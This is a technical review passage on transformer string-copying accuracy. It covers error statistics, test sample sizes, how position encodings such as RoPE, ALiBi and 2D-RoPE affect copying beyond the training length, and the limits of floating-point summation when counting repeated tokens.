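The simplest assumption about copying errors is that every token fails with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of a perfect copy of length *L* is then

$$P(\text{exact match}) = (1-p)^L \approx e^{-pL}.$$

With *p* = 0.0001, or one error per 10,000 tokens, a model copies about 99% of 100-token strings perfectly, 90% of 1,000-token strings and 37% of 10,000-token strings, even though its error rate per token is the same at every length. A falling exact-match score is therefore not evidence of a new kind of error. It is more useful to compare the fall with the one a constant *p* would produce.

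That fall is slow, because the strings must become about 22 times longer for exact match to drop from 90% to 10%, whatever the value of *p*. Context matching on random letters produces a steeper fall, because the number of pairs of positions that could match grows with the square of the length. A copier that fails whenever a stretch of five letters repeats drops from 90% to 10% as the strings become 4.7 times longer. A drop within a few tokens of some limit fits neither pattern. Variš and Bojar's model made no errors on 1,000 test strings of 11 to 15 symbols. A constant error rate would therefore put exact match above 99% at 20 symbols, but the model scored zero.

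Plotting the error rate by position gives more detail. Take all the copies that are still correct after *i* tokens and work out what share of them go wrong at the next one. This avoids counting the consequences of earlier mistakes. The experimenter should draw a separate curve for each string length, because the shape points to the cause:

- With independent errors, the curves are flat and at the same height for every length.
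- If longer strings create more false matches or unfamiliar distances, their curves are higher, possibly from the first few letters.
- If the model fails once it has written more than it ever wrote in training, the error rate jumps at the same letter for every length, the 51st in the 50-letter example.
- If the context window is the problem, the jump comes earlier in longer strings. With a window of 420 tokens, it comes after letter 168 of a 250-letter copy but after letter 118 of a 300-letter copy.

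Such a plot takes a lot of data. At *p* = 0.0001, copying 1,000 strings of 1,000 tokens yields only about 95 first errors. With ten position ranges, each range would get nine or ten of them, and chance alone would often change a count by three.

### How many strings to test

A perfect score on a small test is weak evidence that a model copies reliably. A model that fails on a share *f* of strings has a (1 − *f*)⁵⁰ chance of passing 50 in a row, which is still 5% when *f* is 5.8%. If *n* trials produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*. That limit is 0.2% for the 1,500 strings that Veitsman and colleagues tested at each length and 0.15% for the 2,000 that Zavoral and colleagues tested in each ten-token band. An experimenter needs about 30,000 strings to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure when the failure rate is 1 in 10,000.

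If tokens fail at the same rate in long and short strings, which is in doubt, long strings can limit the estimated failure rate with fewer test strings. Fifty perfect copies of 1,000 tokens would then count as 50,000 correct tokens in a row, which would limit *p* to about 0.006% and the failure rate on 50-token strings to 0.3%.

Comparing two models takes more strings than people tend to expect. If a model with a true score of 90% copies 50 strings, its measured score has a standard error of about four percentage points. Reliably telling 90% from 95% takes around 430 strings per model, or fewer if both models copy the same strings and the experimenter compares their results on each string. Measuring how much the scores vary between training runs requires training each model several times, not testing it on more strings.

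### A sharp drop after training on short strings

In *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) claim that copying accuracy has a length threshold. They fine-tuned pretrained models to copy random strings of at most 50 tokens, stopping when a model copied 50-token strings perfectly or after 10,000 steps. They then tested longer strings that still fitted in each model's context window. As the strings grew longer, exact match stayed near 100% and then fell abruptly, at a different length for each model. Sigmoid (S-shaped) curves fitted the results with a median R² of 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

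The flat stretch near 100% followed by a steep fall is better evidence of a threshold than the good sigmoid fit. The fit alone isn't evidence, because a sigmoid fitted to the gradual curve (1 − *p*)^*L*, at evenly spaced lengths from zero to 5/*p*, also reaches an R² of about 0.95.

Meyer and colleagues explain the fall with a counting argument. A transformer represents each token of its prompt as a vector of *d* numbers. These numbers stay within some radius *r*, and the model can't distinguish values closer together than its precision *ε*. Each number can take at most 1 + 2*r*/*ε* distinguishable values, so a prompt of *m* vectors can take at most (1 + 2*r*/*ε*)^(*dm*) distinguishable forms. A model that always writes its most probable token produces one output per prompt. With a vocabulary of *V* tokens, there are *Vⁿ* possible outputs of length *n*, and once these outnumber the distinguishable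 prompts, the model can't produce all of them. Beyond that length, each extra token divides the maximum share it can produce by *V*.

This bound works well for its original task, in which researchers searched for a few input vectors that would make a frozen model produce a chosen text. The longest text the model could produce this way grew in proportion to the number of vectors, as predicted. For Pythia-160M, the smallest Pythia model in the study, the bound is about 836 output tokens per vector, and the researchers measured about 90 for passages from books. Copying is far less demanding because the prompt contains the whole source string, so the model has to produce only one token per prompt vector, however long the string is.

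Meyer and colleagues therefore rely on a second bound, which holds for prompts of any length. It treats a prompt as a distribution of vectors and assumes that a transformer can't tell apart two distributions that are close enough together. On that assumption, some outputs are out of reach when

$$n > \left(1+\frac{4r}{\varepsilon}\right)^{d}\,\frac{\ln\!\left(e+e\,(2r/\varepsilon)^q\right)}{\ln V},$$

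where *q* is a setting of the distance measure. The dimension *d* is now an exponent, and this makes the bound enormous. Gemma-3 270M has the smallest dimension of the models whose constants the paper lists, with *d* = 640, *r* = 10.74 and *V* = 262,144. Taking *q* = 1 and the rounding precision of 16-bit arithmetic, *ε* = 1/1,024, the bound is a number of tokens with almost 3,000 digits.

The counting argument may well be correct, but it can't account for a drop inside a context window, however coarse the model's precision for whole distributions is. Nobody has measured that precision, and it may be much coarser than rounding error. But two distributions within a radius *r* are never more than 2*r* apart, so at *ε* = 2*r* the model couldn't tell any prompts apart, and even then the bound is above 10³⁰⁴ tokens. Meyer and colleagues leave an empirical test of this second bound to future work.

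The 50-token training limit is a much more likely cause. After Lindqvist and Orvieto trained their transformer to copy passages of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, it copied perfectly at every length they tested up to 4,096, but its accuracy fell to 3% at 8,192. Fine-tuning Meyer and colleagues' models again on strings of up to 100 or 200 tokens could settle the question, because the drop in accuracy would move if it came from the training examples rather than the architecture.

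## How the position encoding affects copying beyond the training length

When a string is longer than any in training, the model has to copy letters across distances it was not trained on. Some position encodings keep context matching accurate over long distances, while others make position matching easier to learn.

### A distance that depends on the string

The distance to the next source letter equals the length of the source, so it is 50 places for a string of 50 letters and 500 places for a string of 500.

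RoPE can express any one of these distances. It treats each query and key as a list of number pairs and rotates pair *i* by an angle β*ᵢ* for every place in the text. Suppose a head gives every token the same key and the same query, with an extra turn of the query that corresponds to Δ places. The score for a token *s* places back is then proportional to

$$\sum_i \cos\big(\beta_i (s-\Delta)\big).$$

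Every cosine equals 1 when *s* = Δ, so the head attends to the token Δ places back. With Δ = 50, it copies any string of 50 letters. On a string of 500, the same head first fetches letter 451 instead of letter 1. It reaches the end of the source after 50 letters, and from the 52nd letter onwards it fetches letters from its own copy.

A deeper model doesn't have to use one fixed distance. An earlier layer can compute the source's length and adjust the query, or number the letters from the markers before them. But on strings longer than those in training, both methods need numbers that the model has never used. A model trained on strings of up to 50 letters has used only numbers up to 50. To copy letter 437 of a 500-letter string, it has to attend 500 places back or identify a letter as the 437th after a marker.

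Context matching doesn't need position numbers, so it can keep working on strings longer than those in training if the encoding doesn't disrupt the search for matching letters.

### Encodings that preserve context matching

Jelassi and colleagues compared RoPE, ALiBi, NoPE and Hard-ALiBi in 12-layer transformers. They trained each model on random letter strings of up to 50 letters until it copied those lengths perfectly, then tested it on strings of up to 1,000. RoPE did worst by a wide margin, while ALiBi and NoPE lost accuracy much more gradually. Hard-ALiBi was almost perfect up to 1,000 letters, where the source and copy together were nearly five times as long as the training window.

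Jelassi and colleagues think RoPE did badly because its rotations change the attention scores more abruptly at long distances than the other encodings do. For example, a pair of numbers that turns by 0.01 radians per place turns 29 degrees over 50 places. If an attention head uses this pair to match letters, the pair still adds 88% of its full contribution to the score. At about 314 places the contribution is fully negative, so a correct match lowers the score. At 500 places the pair has turned 286 degrees and contributes 28%. Pairs that turn fast enough to complete a circle within 50 places produce no new angles at longer distances, but slower pairs do, and training on short strings doesn't teach the model to compensate for those new angles.

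ALiBi uses a distance penalty instead of angles, and the penalty keeps growing beyond the training length. Jelassi and colleagues' models have 16 heads, and the head with the gentlest slope subtracts 1/256 of a point from a token's score for each place of distance. A token 50 places back loses 0.2 points in that head, which has little effect. A token 500 places back loses about 2 points, which cuts its weight to a seventh of that of a nearby token with the same match score. At 1,000 places, its weight falls to about a fiftieth. The head can still find the right letter if the match is strong enough, so accuracy can decline slowly.

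NoPE applies no penalty, yet it also gets worse with length. One possible reason is competition from the other tokens. Jelassi and colleagues' proof includes a bound on this effect: if the correct token scores at least *g* points more than each of *K* others, its weight is at least

$$\frac{1}{1+K e^{-g}}.$$

With a gap of 8 points, the bound guarantees 97% of the weight among 100 tokens but only 60% among 2,000. The gap must grow with the logarithm of the length to keep the guarantee constant. This applies to any head that attends to the whole text, whatever the position encoding.

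NoPE also makes it harder to tell which letters came just before a given one. A head that spreads its attention evenly gives the start marker a share of 1/*t* at position *t*. If the model uses this share to track position, the values for tokens 50 and 51 differ by about 0.0004, and those for tokens 500 and 501 differ by a hundredth of that. A model that can't reliably identify the preceding letters will search for the wrong context.

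Hard-ALiBi keeps longer strings from introducing unfamiliar distances. Its short-window heads collect the recent letters over the same distances in a string of 1,000 letters as in one of 50. The encoding adds nothing to the unrestricted heads' scores at any distance when they search the source. Longer strings still bring more competing tokens and more repeats.

A related experiment by Jelassi and colleagues supports this account. They gave models a short sequence, then a longer string containing it, and asked for the letters that followed the sequence in the string. After training on strings of at most 30 tokens, the transformer with Hard-ALiBi extrapolated better than those with NoPE or ALiBi. The researchers suggest that NoPE and ALiBi make it harder to match n-grams over long distances, but they didn't test this explanation.

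Hard-ALiBi's success depends on the strings having few long repeats. If the source were a block of ten letters repeated 100 times, each of the five-letter contexts that the trained model seems to rely on would occur about 100 times, and the model couldn't use context matching to determine when to stop. The comparison therefore ranks the encodings by how well they preserve context matching, and is little help in choosing one for repetitive strings.

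### Strings that require position matching

Wen and colleagues made position matching much more important by training on imbalanced binary strings of 1 to 100 tokens. They compared four standard encodings, RoPE, ALiBi, NoPE and RNoPE, the last of which alternates layers with and without RoPE. For each encoding, they trained eight 12-layer transformers from scratch with different random starting points, because results varied noticeably between runs, especially just beyond the training length. They tested the models on longer uniform, imbalanced and recursive-flip strings.

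None of the four encodings extrapolated reliably on binary strings, including ALiBi and NoPE, whose performance had declined gradually on random letters. The two studies are compatible because binary strings contain far more repetition than strings of random letters.

Wen and colleagues also trained one-layer models, which have a stricter limit. Their impossibility theorem covers every encoding that depends only on distance, including RoPE, ALiBi, NoPE and Hard-ALiBi, and it applies even to binary strings of up to five tokens.

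The idea behind the theorem is that, in a single layer, a source token's score depends only on which symbol it is, which symbol the model wrote last, and how far apart they are. None of these gives the length of the source. Suppose the model has just written a 0. It needs the symbol three places back if the source has three tokens, and five places back if it has five, but the head scores distances the same way in both cases. The markers can add to the head's output, but they can't change the source tokens' scores relative to one another.

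With two layers, the earlier layer can supply the missing information. Wen and colleagues proved that a two-layer RoPE transformer of fixed width can copy every binary string up to a length proportional to ρ²/log ρ, where ρ is the limit on the norm of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares). Doubling ρ nearly quadruples this length. The 12-layer models that failed therefore had ten more layers than the construction needs.

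### What a transformer can represent and what training finds

The two-layer theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training on short strings leads to them, and its proof allows RoPE's rotation speeds to be set to suit the task. Many different settings of the weights copy every string of up to 100 tokens perfectly. Only some of them also copy strings of 101 or 1,000 tokens, and examples of up to 100 tokens can't show which ones do.

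Wen and colleagues conclude that training, and not only a limit on what transformers can represent, makes models less likely to use position matching. Their attention maps are consistent with this, since the pattern of attention to the markers breaks up once the copy exceeds the training length. They do not explain why training has this effect in RoPE models with several layers.

Other tasks also show such a gap. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) compared the predictions of seven theories with the performance of trained transformers. Predictions that a task is hard were much more reliable than predictions that it is easy. Their explanation is that "easy" often rests on a hand-built construction that training may never find, or only means that the theory doesn't rule the task out.

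Altabaa and colleagues tested extrapolation by training models on inputs of size 8 to 32 and evaluating them on sizes up to 256. They tried nine position encodings, three model sizes and five random seeds, and found that different tasks needed different encodings. An encoding that works well for another task may therefore not work well for copying.

Their suite has no copying task. The closest task is 1-hop induction, a single lookup of the kind an induction head performs. Small transformers learned it and extrapolated, although the researchers proved that it can't be expressed in a version of C-RASP that moves information between positions only by counting.

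That success is weaker evidence for copying than it may seem. Altabaa and colleagues counted a task as solved at a given size if at least one of the 135 models trained for it scored above 90%, after a correction for guessing, at every test size up to that one. Copying a string requires a correct lookup at every step. If errors were independent, a model with 90% accuracy per lookup would copy only about 0.5% of 50-letter strings perfectly.

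### Random positions during training

Changing the position numbers instead of the strings can make training cover longer strings. Veitsman and colleagues did this with a random offset, but the offset leaves the spacing between tokens unchanged.

Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026), in *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*, randomise the spacing as well. For each training input, they draw one random number between 0 and 1,000 per token, sort the numbers, and use them as positions. At test time, they space the positions evenly over the same range. Tokens in a longer input are therefore closer together, but their positions stay within the range the model trained on.

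If the training inputs have 50 tokens, the gaps between neighbouring positions average about 20 but vary widely. A test input of 100 tokens has positions 5, 15, 25 and so on, with gaps of 10. About 39% of the training gaps are at least that small, so the model has seen many of them. An input of 500 tokens has gaps of 2. Only about 10% of the training gaps are that small, and long runs of them almost never occur in training, so the method should become less reliable as the input grows.

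Shimizu and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers to copy sequences of up to 20 words and tested them on up to 40. The original transformer's encoding adds a pattern of sine and cosine waves to each token's vector. With this encoding and ordinary position numbers, the models barely extrapolated. Random position numbers raised exact-match accuracy to roughly 80% at twice the training length, while accuracy with no position encoding (NoPE) had already fallen to about 20% at 1.5 times the training length. If word errors are independent, 80% on 40 words corresponds to about one error in 180 words.

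Random positions also helped RoPE, which averaged 83.7% across the unseen lengths. They improved ALiBi too, but by less.

With RoPE, the researchers compared their method with two older ones. Random integer sampling draws whole-number positions from a fixed range, here 1 to 512. Position interpolation trains with ordinary positions and scales down the positions of longer inputs to fit the training range. Both did worse at copying, but neither was tested under its best conditions. Integer sampling often performed poorly even at training lengths, which suggests that it needed more than the 40,000 training steps it got. Interpolation normally includes brief fine-tuning on longer inputs, which the researchers left out so that no method had extra training.

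Further tests show that the model needs the same distribution of positions in training and testing. When the researchers drew training positions from a bell curve around the middle of the range but kept test positions evenly spaced, accuracy on longer inputs fell to zero. The model had had little training on positions near either end of the range. When the test positions followed the same bell curve, accuracy recovered to 81.9%. Stretching the range from 1,000 to 100,000 changed accuracy by only 0.1 points.

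The researchers also give an example that the RoPE model miscopied even with random positions. The 21-word source contains "J B J F", which the model copied as "J F J F". It copied everything else correctly. "J" occurs three times in the source, each time with a different successor, so context matching could easily have led to the wrong F. But a model that relied on context alone would then have continued with the word after F. This one went back to the second J, so it seems to have used position as well. Without random positions, the model made the same substitution and also left out two words near the end.

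Shimizu and colleagues used models of around 100 million parameters and reported that accuracy declined as inputs got longer. Their copying test stopped at 40 words, so it can't show whether random positions would help on strings ten times the training length.

### Arranging the text in rows

Wen and colleagues instead changed the coordinates so that the distance no longer depends on the string. Their encoding, 2D-RoPE, gives every token a row number and a column number. The column number goes up by one with each token. After a line break, the row number goes up by one and the column number returns to zero.

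The grid below shows the prompt and the copy of g h r c p t, with two tokens before the string on each line.

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 0** | Input | : | g | h | **r** | c | p | t | line break |
| **Row 1** | Output | : | g | **h** | | | | | |

The model has just written h in row 1, column 3. The next letter to copy, r, is in row 0, column 4, one row up and one column to the right. The same step leads to the correct letter at every point in the copy, whether the string has 6, 50 or 500 letters. In ordinary numbering, r is eight places back here, but the corresponding letter in a 500-letter string would be 502 places back.

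In each head, half of the number pairs rotate according to the row and the other half according to the column. A head can therefore attend more strongly to positions at a particular row and column offset, just as a RoPE head can to those at a particular distance.

Wen and colleagues' construction needs only one layer. Every token has the same query and key, so repeated tokens can't draw the head's attention to the wrong place. The weights rotate the query by the amount that corresponds to one row up and one column to the right. All the rotations then cancel for the correct source token, which gets the highest possible score, while some rotation remains for tokens anywhere else. The researchers proved that if the rotation speeds are random, it is very unlikely that any wrong token within the guaranteed length scores close enough to the maximum to cause a copying error.

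The guaranteed length is ρ^(*d*/12), where ρ is again the limit on the norm of the weights and *d* is the dimension of the encoding. With the prompt format in the grid, *d* must be at least 120, so the guaranteed length grows at least as fast as ρ¹⁰. For two layers of ordinary RoPE, the guaranteed length grows more slowly than ρ².

Wen and colleagues also proved that, with high probability, any one-layer weights that give the lowest possible loss on strings up to length *L*, under a generous limit on the size of each weight, also copy every binary string up to length *L* raised to the power √*d*/2. This is stronger than their result for ordinary RoPE, which shows only that good weights exist. The proof doesn't establish that training reaches such weights, and it assumes random rotation speeds, whereas the experiments used RoPE's usual series of speeds.

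After training on strings of 1 to 100 tokens, one-layer 2D-RoPE models perfectly copied strings about 1,000 times the training length, and 12-layer models did so up to about 100 times. This difference doesn't show that extra layers hurt extrapolation, because the 12-layer models couldn't be tested at 1,000 times the training length. Their maximum context of 26,000 tokens only had room for a source string of about 13,000 tokens and its copy.

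The researchers tested ten strings per length interval on each of eight models, so copying "perfectly" means making 80 copies in an interval without an error. That result is compatible with a failure rate of almost 4%.

### Where the line breaks fall

2D-RoPE depends on a line break between the source and the copy. Without one, both are in the same row, the column numbers continue from the source into the copy, and the distance between a token and its copy again equals the length of the string plus a constant. When Wen and colleagues replaced the line break with an asterisk, 2D-RoPE lost most of its advantage on longer strings.

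Line breaks inside the source cause another problem. If the source has 30 lines, each line of the copy is about 30 rows below its original. The columns still line up, but the model has to attend to a position some number of rows above, and that number depends on the prompt. The distance that varies is now counted in lines instead of letters, so it is much smaller. The wording of the prompt also matters, because adding or removing tokens before the string on either line changes the required column step.

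Auto-2D-RoPE is Wen and colleagues' attempt to let the model learn where rows begin. In each layer, the model computes two numbers between 0 and 1, *u* and *v*, from the current token's vector and uses them to update the coordinates of the next token:

$$\text{column}_{i+1} = u_i\,\text{column}_i + v_i, \qquad \text{row}_{i+1} = \text{row}_i + (1-u_i).$$

If *u* and *v* are both close to 1, the next token is one column further along the same row. If both are close to 0, the next token starts a new row at column zero. The model can learn to produce small values of *u* and *v* at an asterisk or any other separator. When an asterisk replaced the line break, Auto-2D-RoPE still extrapolated to longer strings.

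The learned coordinates may also limit how long a string the model can copy. The function that produces *u* never reaches exactly 1, and any shortfall accumulates. With *u* = 0.999 and *v* close to 1, neighbouring letters are about 0.9 columns apart after 100 letters, 0.37 after 1,000 and less than 0.01 after 5,000. Source and copy can stay aligned if both go through the same updates, but the head would become less and less able to distinguish one letter from the next. A model would have to learn values of *u* very close to 1 to copy long strings this way.

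Auto-2D-RoPE also took three times as many training steps as plain 2D-RoPE in the 12-layer experiments. Wen and colleagues list larger-scale training as future work.

### Pretrained models

The models so far only copied. Wen and colleagues also pretrained language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters on web text, in windows of about 2,000 tokens, varying only the position encoding. They then fine-tuned each model on 200,000 imbalanced binary strings of up to about 1,000 tokens. The table gives exact-match accuracy on strings of the same kind. The 1K column is within the training range.

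| Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Encoding | 1K | 2K | 4K | 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 7 billion | RoPE | 97.2% | 14.8% | 0% | 0% |
| | | 2D-RoPE | 97.4% | 69.2% | 33.4% | 2.4% |
| 730 million | 15 billion | RoPE | 97.0% | 11.0% | 0% | 0% |
| | | 2D-RoPE | 99.4% | 74.6% | 12.8% | 0% |
| 730 million | 100 billion | RoPE | 99.6% | 29.2% | 0% | 0% |
| | | 2D-RoPE | 100% | 96.3% | 72.8% | 15.8% |
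| 1.4 billion | 28 billion | RoPE | 99.6% | 26.8% | 0% | 0% |
| | | 2D-RoPE | 100% | 100% | 92.0% | 61.8% |

2D-RoPE did better at every model size once the strings were longer than in training, but it fell well short of the hundredfold extrapolation of the 12-layer models trained only to copy. The two 730-million-parameter versions had the same architecture and copying examples, but more pretraining on web text raised 2D-RoPE's accuracy at 4K from 12.8% to 72.8%. Higher learning rates in fine-tuning generally improved copying but reduced scores on common-sense questions.

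The 1K column helps show whether errors on long strings have the same cause as errors within the training range. In the smallest models, 2D-RoPE raised accuracy at 2K from 14.8% to 69.2% but lowered the failure rate at 1K only from 2.8% to 2.6%. An encoding can therefore remove many errors on long strings without making copying at familiar lengths noticeably more reliable. At 730 million parameters and 15 billion pretraining tokens, however, 2D-RoPE lowered the failure rate at 1K from 3.0% to 0.6%. Each figure comes from a single fine-tuned model, so differences of this size could also come from chance variation between training runs.

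Alternating layers of RoPE and 2D-RoPE gave less consistent results. At 1.4 billion parameters, the mixture reached 73.6% at 2K but only 3.6% at 4K. In the 730-million-parameter model with less pretraining, it did no better at 2K than RoPE alone.

2D-RoPE improved copying with little harm to other measures of performance. Average scores on common-sense benchmarks differed by at most 1.2 points between RoPE and 2D-RoPE, and 2D-RoPE scored higher in all but the smallest model. For the models pretrained on 100 billion tokens, the loss on held-out web text (lower is better) was 2.381 with RoPE and 2.388 with 2D-RoPE.

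The advantage also held in a more practical copying task. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned the 350-million-parameter models to turn a comma-separated series of measurements into a Python list, using series of 50 to 150 values that repeated every two to eight values. The 2D-RoPE model converted series up to three times as long without an error, while the RoPE model extrapolated only a little.

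## Long runs of one symbol and knowing when to stop

To copy a string of 300 b's, a model has to write b 300 times and then write the end marker. The letters are easy to predict, so the string isolates the model's ability to stop at the right point, which depends entirely on the count. The model must write another b after 299 letters and stop after 300, even though the last 299 tokens are the same in both cases.

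A failure to stop barely lowers token accuracy, since only one of the 301 predictions is wrong under teacher forcing. The training loss is almost as insensitive. A model that gives the end marker a 1-in-300 chance at every step hasn't learned to count at all, but its average loss on this string is only 0.022 per token, compared with 3.26 for guessing random letters.

### Where a count could come from

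Attention returns a weighted average of value vectors, and in the first layer identical letters have identical value vectors. Moving weight from one b to another therefore leaves the average unchanged. Guo and colleagues point out that RoPE and ALiBi don't solve this problem, since both change only the weights. Only the markers differ from the repeated letter, so any information about length has to come from how much weight the markers receive.

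In a head that spreads its attention evenly, the start marker gets 1/*t* of it after *t* tokens, so at about 2,000 tokens, one more letter changes the marker's share by only 0.05%. The number format bfloat16, common in language-model training, keeps eight significant binary digits, so neighbouring numbers differ by 0.4% to 0.8%. Stored in this format, the share changes only about once every 15 letters. A model can combine several heads to get a finer reading, but it has to work with very small differences.

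### Sums that stop growing

Guo and colleagues proved that, for one class of transformers, the count eventually disappears completely. The proof depends on how the program computes a weighted average. The program adds up the weights and the weighted values one token at a time and, in the proof, rounds after every addition.

Suppose every token adds 1 to a sum in bfloat16. The sum is exact up to 256. Just above that, bfloat16's eight significant binary digits can represent only even integers, so 257 falls halfway between 256 and 258. The standard rule rounds a tie to the number whose eighth digit is zero, which here is 256. So 256 + 1 = 256, and the sum stays there however many ones follow. Mikaitis and Woolfenden (2026), in *Analysis and Detection of Stagnation in Floating-Point Summation*, call this stagnation. In 32-bit floating point, which has 24 significant binary digits, a sum of ones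 stagnates at 16,777,216.

Any finite format has the same problem. If the repeated term is positive, the rounded sum never decreases. A format with *p* bits has at most 2^*p* different values, so the sum stops changing after at most 2^*p* additions. For bfloat16 that limit is 65,536, although a sum of ones stops changing after only 256.

### From a stagnant sum to an endless copy

Late in a long copy of b's, the tokens a head attends to fall into three stretches. The far stretch contains the source, the markers and the earliest copied letters, which stay the same as the copy grows. The near stretch contains the latest letters, always at the same few distances. The middle stretch is a long run of b's with identical vectors, all far enough away to get the same position penalty. Writing one more letter lengthens only this middle stretch. If the sums have already stagnated there, the head returns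 exactly the same output as before.

The letters that come late enough in the copy then enter the next layer with identical vectors, so the argument applies again. After *D* layers, the prediction stops depending on the number of copied letters once that number reaches

$$\kappa = \sum_{\ell=1}^{D} (n_\ell + 2^p),$$

where $n_\ell$ is the distance at which the position penalties in layer $\ell$ become constant.

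Suppose the source has *L* letters, with *L* − 1 at least κ. After copying *L* − 1 letters, a correct model writes one more b. After *L* letters it computes the same scores, so it writes b again instead of the end marker and continues until the context window is full. The model therefore either makes a mistake before completing the copy or fails to stop afterwards. More heads or wider layers don't help, because each sum stagnates separately.

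The theorem covers three encodings:

- NoPE.
- Hard-ALiBi, if the short windows are no longer than 2^*p* tokens.
- ALiBi, if the program computes each penalty by adding the slope to the previous penalty and rounding. With a slope of 1/2 in bfloat16, the penalty stagnates at 128, after 256 places. If the program multiplies the slope by the distance instead, the penalty keeps growing and the theorem doesn't apply.

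The theorem requires that additions run strictly from left to right, with rounding at each step, and that *D* × 2^*p* grow more slowly than the longest string the model has to copy. For a six-layer NoPE model in bfloat16, the guaranteed failure begins only after 393,216 copied letters. Sums can stagnate much sooner, but software for graphics processors usually adds in blocks and keeps the running totals in 32 bits. Mikaitis and Woolfenden list higher precision and a different order of summation among the remedies for stagnation. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that exact sums could still carry information about length, and they leave open whether the proof extends to other ways of adding. The theorem is therefore a poor explanation for failures at a few thousand letters on real hardware, where the tiny differences in marker weight are a more likely cause.

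### Why RoPE needs another explanation

The proof fails at its first step for RoPE models because RoPE's rotations keep changing with distance, so the letters in the middle stretch never contribute identically. These models still make mistakes when copying long runs.

Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) offer a possible reason in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*. They found that when one token repeats *n* times after a fixed opening, the last token's vector converges, as *n* grows, to the vector that token would have on its own. The opening stays the same length, so its share of the attention shrinks towards zero. The result holds for any bounded positional encoding that acts only on queries and keys, such as RoPE. In Llama 2, they observed the convergence in the first layer's output within 500 repeats of words such as "cat" and "dog".

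When a model copies a run of one letter, the whole context is that letter repeated, except for a few markers. As the markers' influence fades, contexts that differ by a single letter produce nearly the same vectors. *Transformers need glasses!* (2024) measured a similar effect in Gemma 7B, a language model from Google. With repeated digits, the differences between the model's internal vectors approached the limit of machine precision at a sequence length of around 50.

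Fading influence explains why stopping gets harder, but it doesn't predict the length at which a copy fails or whether the model stops too early or too late. Yona and colleagues studied a different failure, in which models drift from the repeated word into unrelated text. They traced it to neurons that normally respond to the first token of a text but also respond to long repeats. These neurons activated after 450 repeats in a Llama 1 model and 4,000 in a Llama 3 model, so the threshold varies widely even within one model family.

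### Training on runs of up to 2,000 letters

Guo and colleagues ruled out the possibility that models fail on long runs because they saw few of them in training. They trained models from scratch on copying alone, with source lengths drawn evenly from 1 to 2,000. One string in ten was random letters, one in ten was a single repeated letter, and the rest came from their run-based recipe, with average run lengths between 1 and 301. Only 52,000 different strings of one repeated letter are possible at these lengths, and at the batch size they used, each appeared between five and nine times on average.

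They compared five standard encodings in six-layer transformers: NoPE, RoPE, ALiBi with directly computed penalties, Hard-ALiBi, and the sine-and-cosine encoding of the original transformer. They trained each model with three random seeds. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of exact-match accuracy across those seeds. The test lengths are just below the training limit: 1,993 letters for the standard encodings and 1,992 for the value-rotation model described below.

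| Encoding | Random letters | Runs averaging 101 letters | One repeated letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoPE | 75.0% ± 24.4 | 0.0% ± 0.0 | 4.9% ± 8.4 |
| RoPE | 97.2% ± 3.0 | 80.9% ± 7.1 | 25.7% ± 36.7 |
| ALiBi | 99.7% ± 0.6 | 92.7% ± 3.8 | 12.2% ± 8.0 |
| Hard-ALiBi | 100% ± 0.0 | 21.5% ± 12.9 | 5.6% ± 0.6 |
| Sine and cosine | 96.9% ± 2.1 | 0.7% ± 0.6 | 2.8% ± 3.9 |
| Value rotation | 100% ± 0.0 | 100% ± 0.0 | 100% ± 0.0 |

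Every standard encoding averages below 26% accuracy on a single repeated letter, even though the strings are within the training length. Hard-ALiBi copies random letters perfectly but fails on most strings with long runs, as expected of a model that relies on context matching.

RoPE's scores differ widely between seeds. Three scores with this mean and standard deviation must include one of about 68% and two below 10%. The same architecture and training recipe can therefore produce a model that usually stops in the right place or one that almost never does. The scores for single-letter strings also rest on less evidence than the others. Guo and colleagues tested 96 strings per length and seed, but only 26 different single-letter strings exist at each length. Repeating a string adds no evidence if the model always picks its most probable token, because it then copies the string the same way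 each time.

### Counting by remainders

The value-rotation model in the last row has only two layers and half the width of the others. Its values carry position information, whereas RoPE's rotations affect only the attention weights, so a token's value is the same at any distance. *The Road to Transformer Upgrades* (Jianlin Su, 2025) explores rotating the values as well. Rotating the values alone gives absolute positions, so the method also rotates the head's output in the opposite direction. If a head at position *t* puts all its weight on a token at position *j*, the two rotations combine into a turn of *t* − *j* steps, and the direction of the returned vector encodes the distance.

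Guo and colleagues use this in their two-layer design to record each letter's offset, its distance from the marker before it. They give the four heads in the first layer prime periods of 5, 7, 11 and 13. In the head with period 5, each step is a fifth of a full turn, so the output can point in only five directions, one for each remainder when the offset is divided by 5.

| Offset | Divided by 5 | Divided by 7 | Divided by 11 | Divided by 13 |
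|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 6 | 10 | 12 |
| 1,001 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6,005 | 0 | 6 | 10 | 12 |

Each offset from 0 to 5,004 has a unique combination of the four remainders, by the Chinese remainder theorem. The combinations repeat every 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 5,005 steps, so 1,000 and 6,005 have the same row.

Suppose the model has copied 1,000 letters. In the hand-built version of the design, the second layer turns each of the four directions one step further, which gives the remainders 1, 0, 0, 0. It then searches for a token with those remainders and finds source letter 1,001. If the source has only 1,000 letters, offset 1,001 holds an end-of-source marker, which the model translates into the copy's end marker. Like Wen and colleagues' 2D-RoPE, the design ignores what the letters are, so repeated letters can't affect the search.

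The search compares a token at offset $\delta_j$ with the last copied letter at offset $\delta_t$ using the score

$$\sum_{q} \left[\cos\left(\frac{2\pi(\delta_j-\delta_t-1)}{q}\right)-1\right],$$

where *q* runs over the four periods. The right token scores 0 and every other offset within the 5,005 steps scores less. The letters on either side of the right one miss on all four remainders and lose 1.34 points. The closest competitor is 1,925 places away, where three remainders match and the fourth is off by one, and it still loses 0.11. Scaling up the scores turns these gaps into almost complete attention on the right token. The gaps depend on the periods and stay the same as the string gets longer, so the method tolerates coarse arithmetic. Guo and colleagues proved that the number of bits it needs grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the maximum length.

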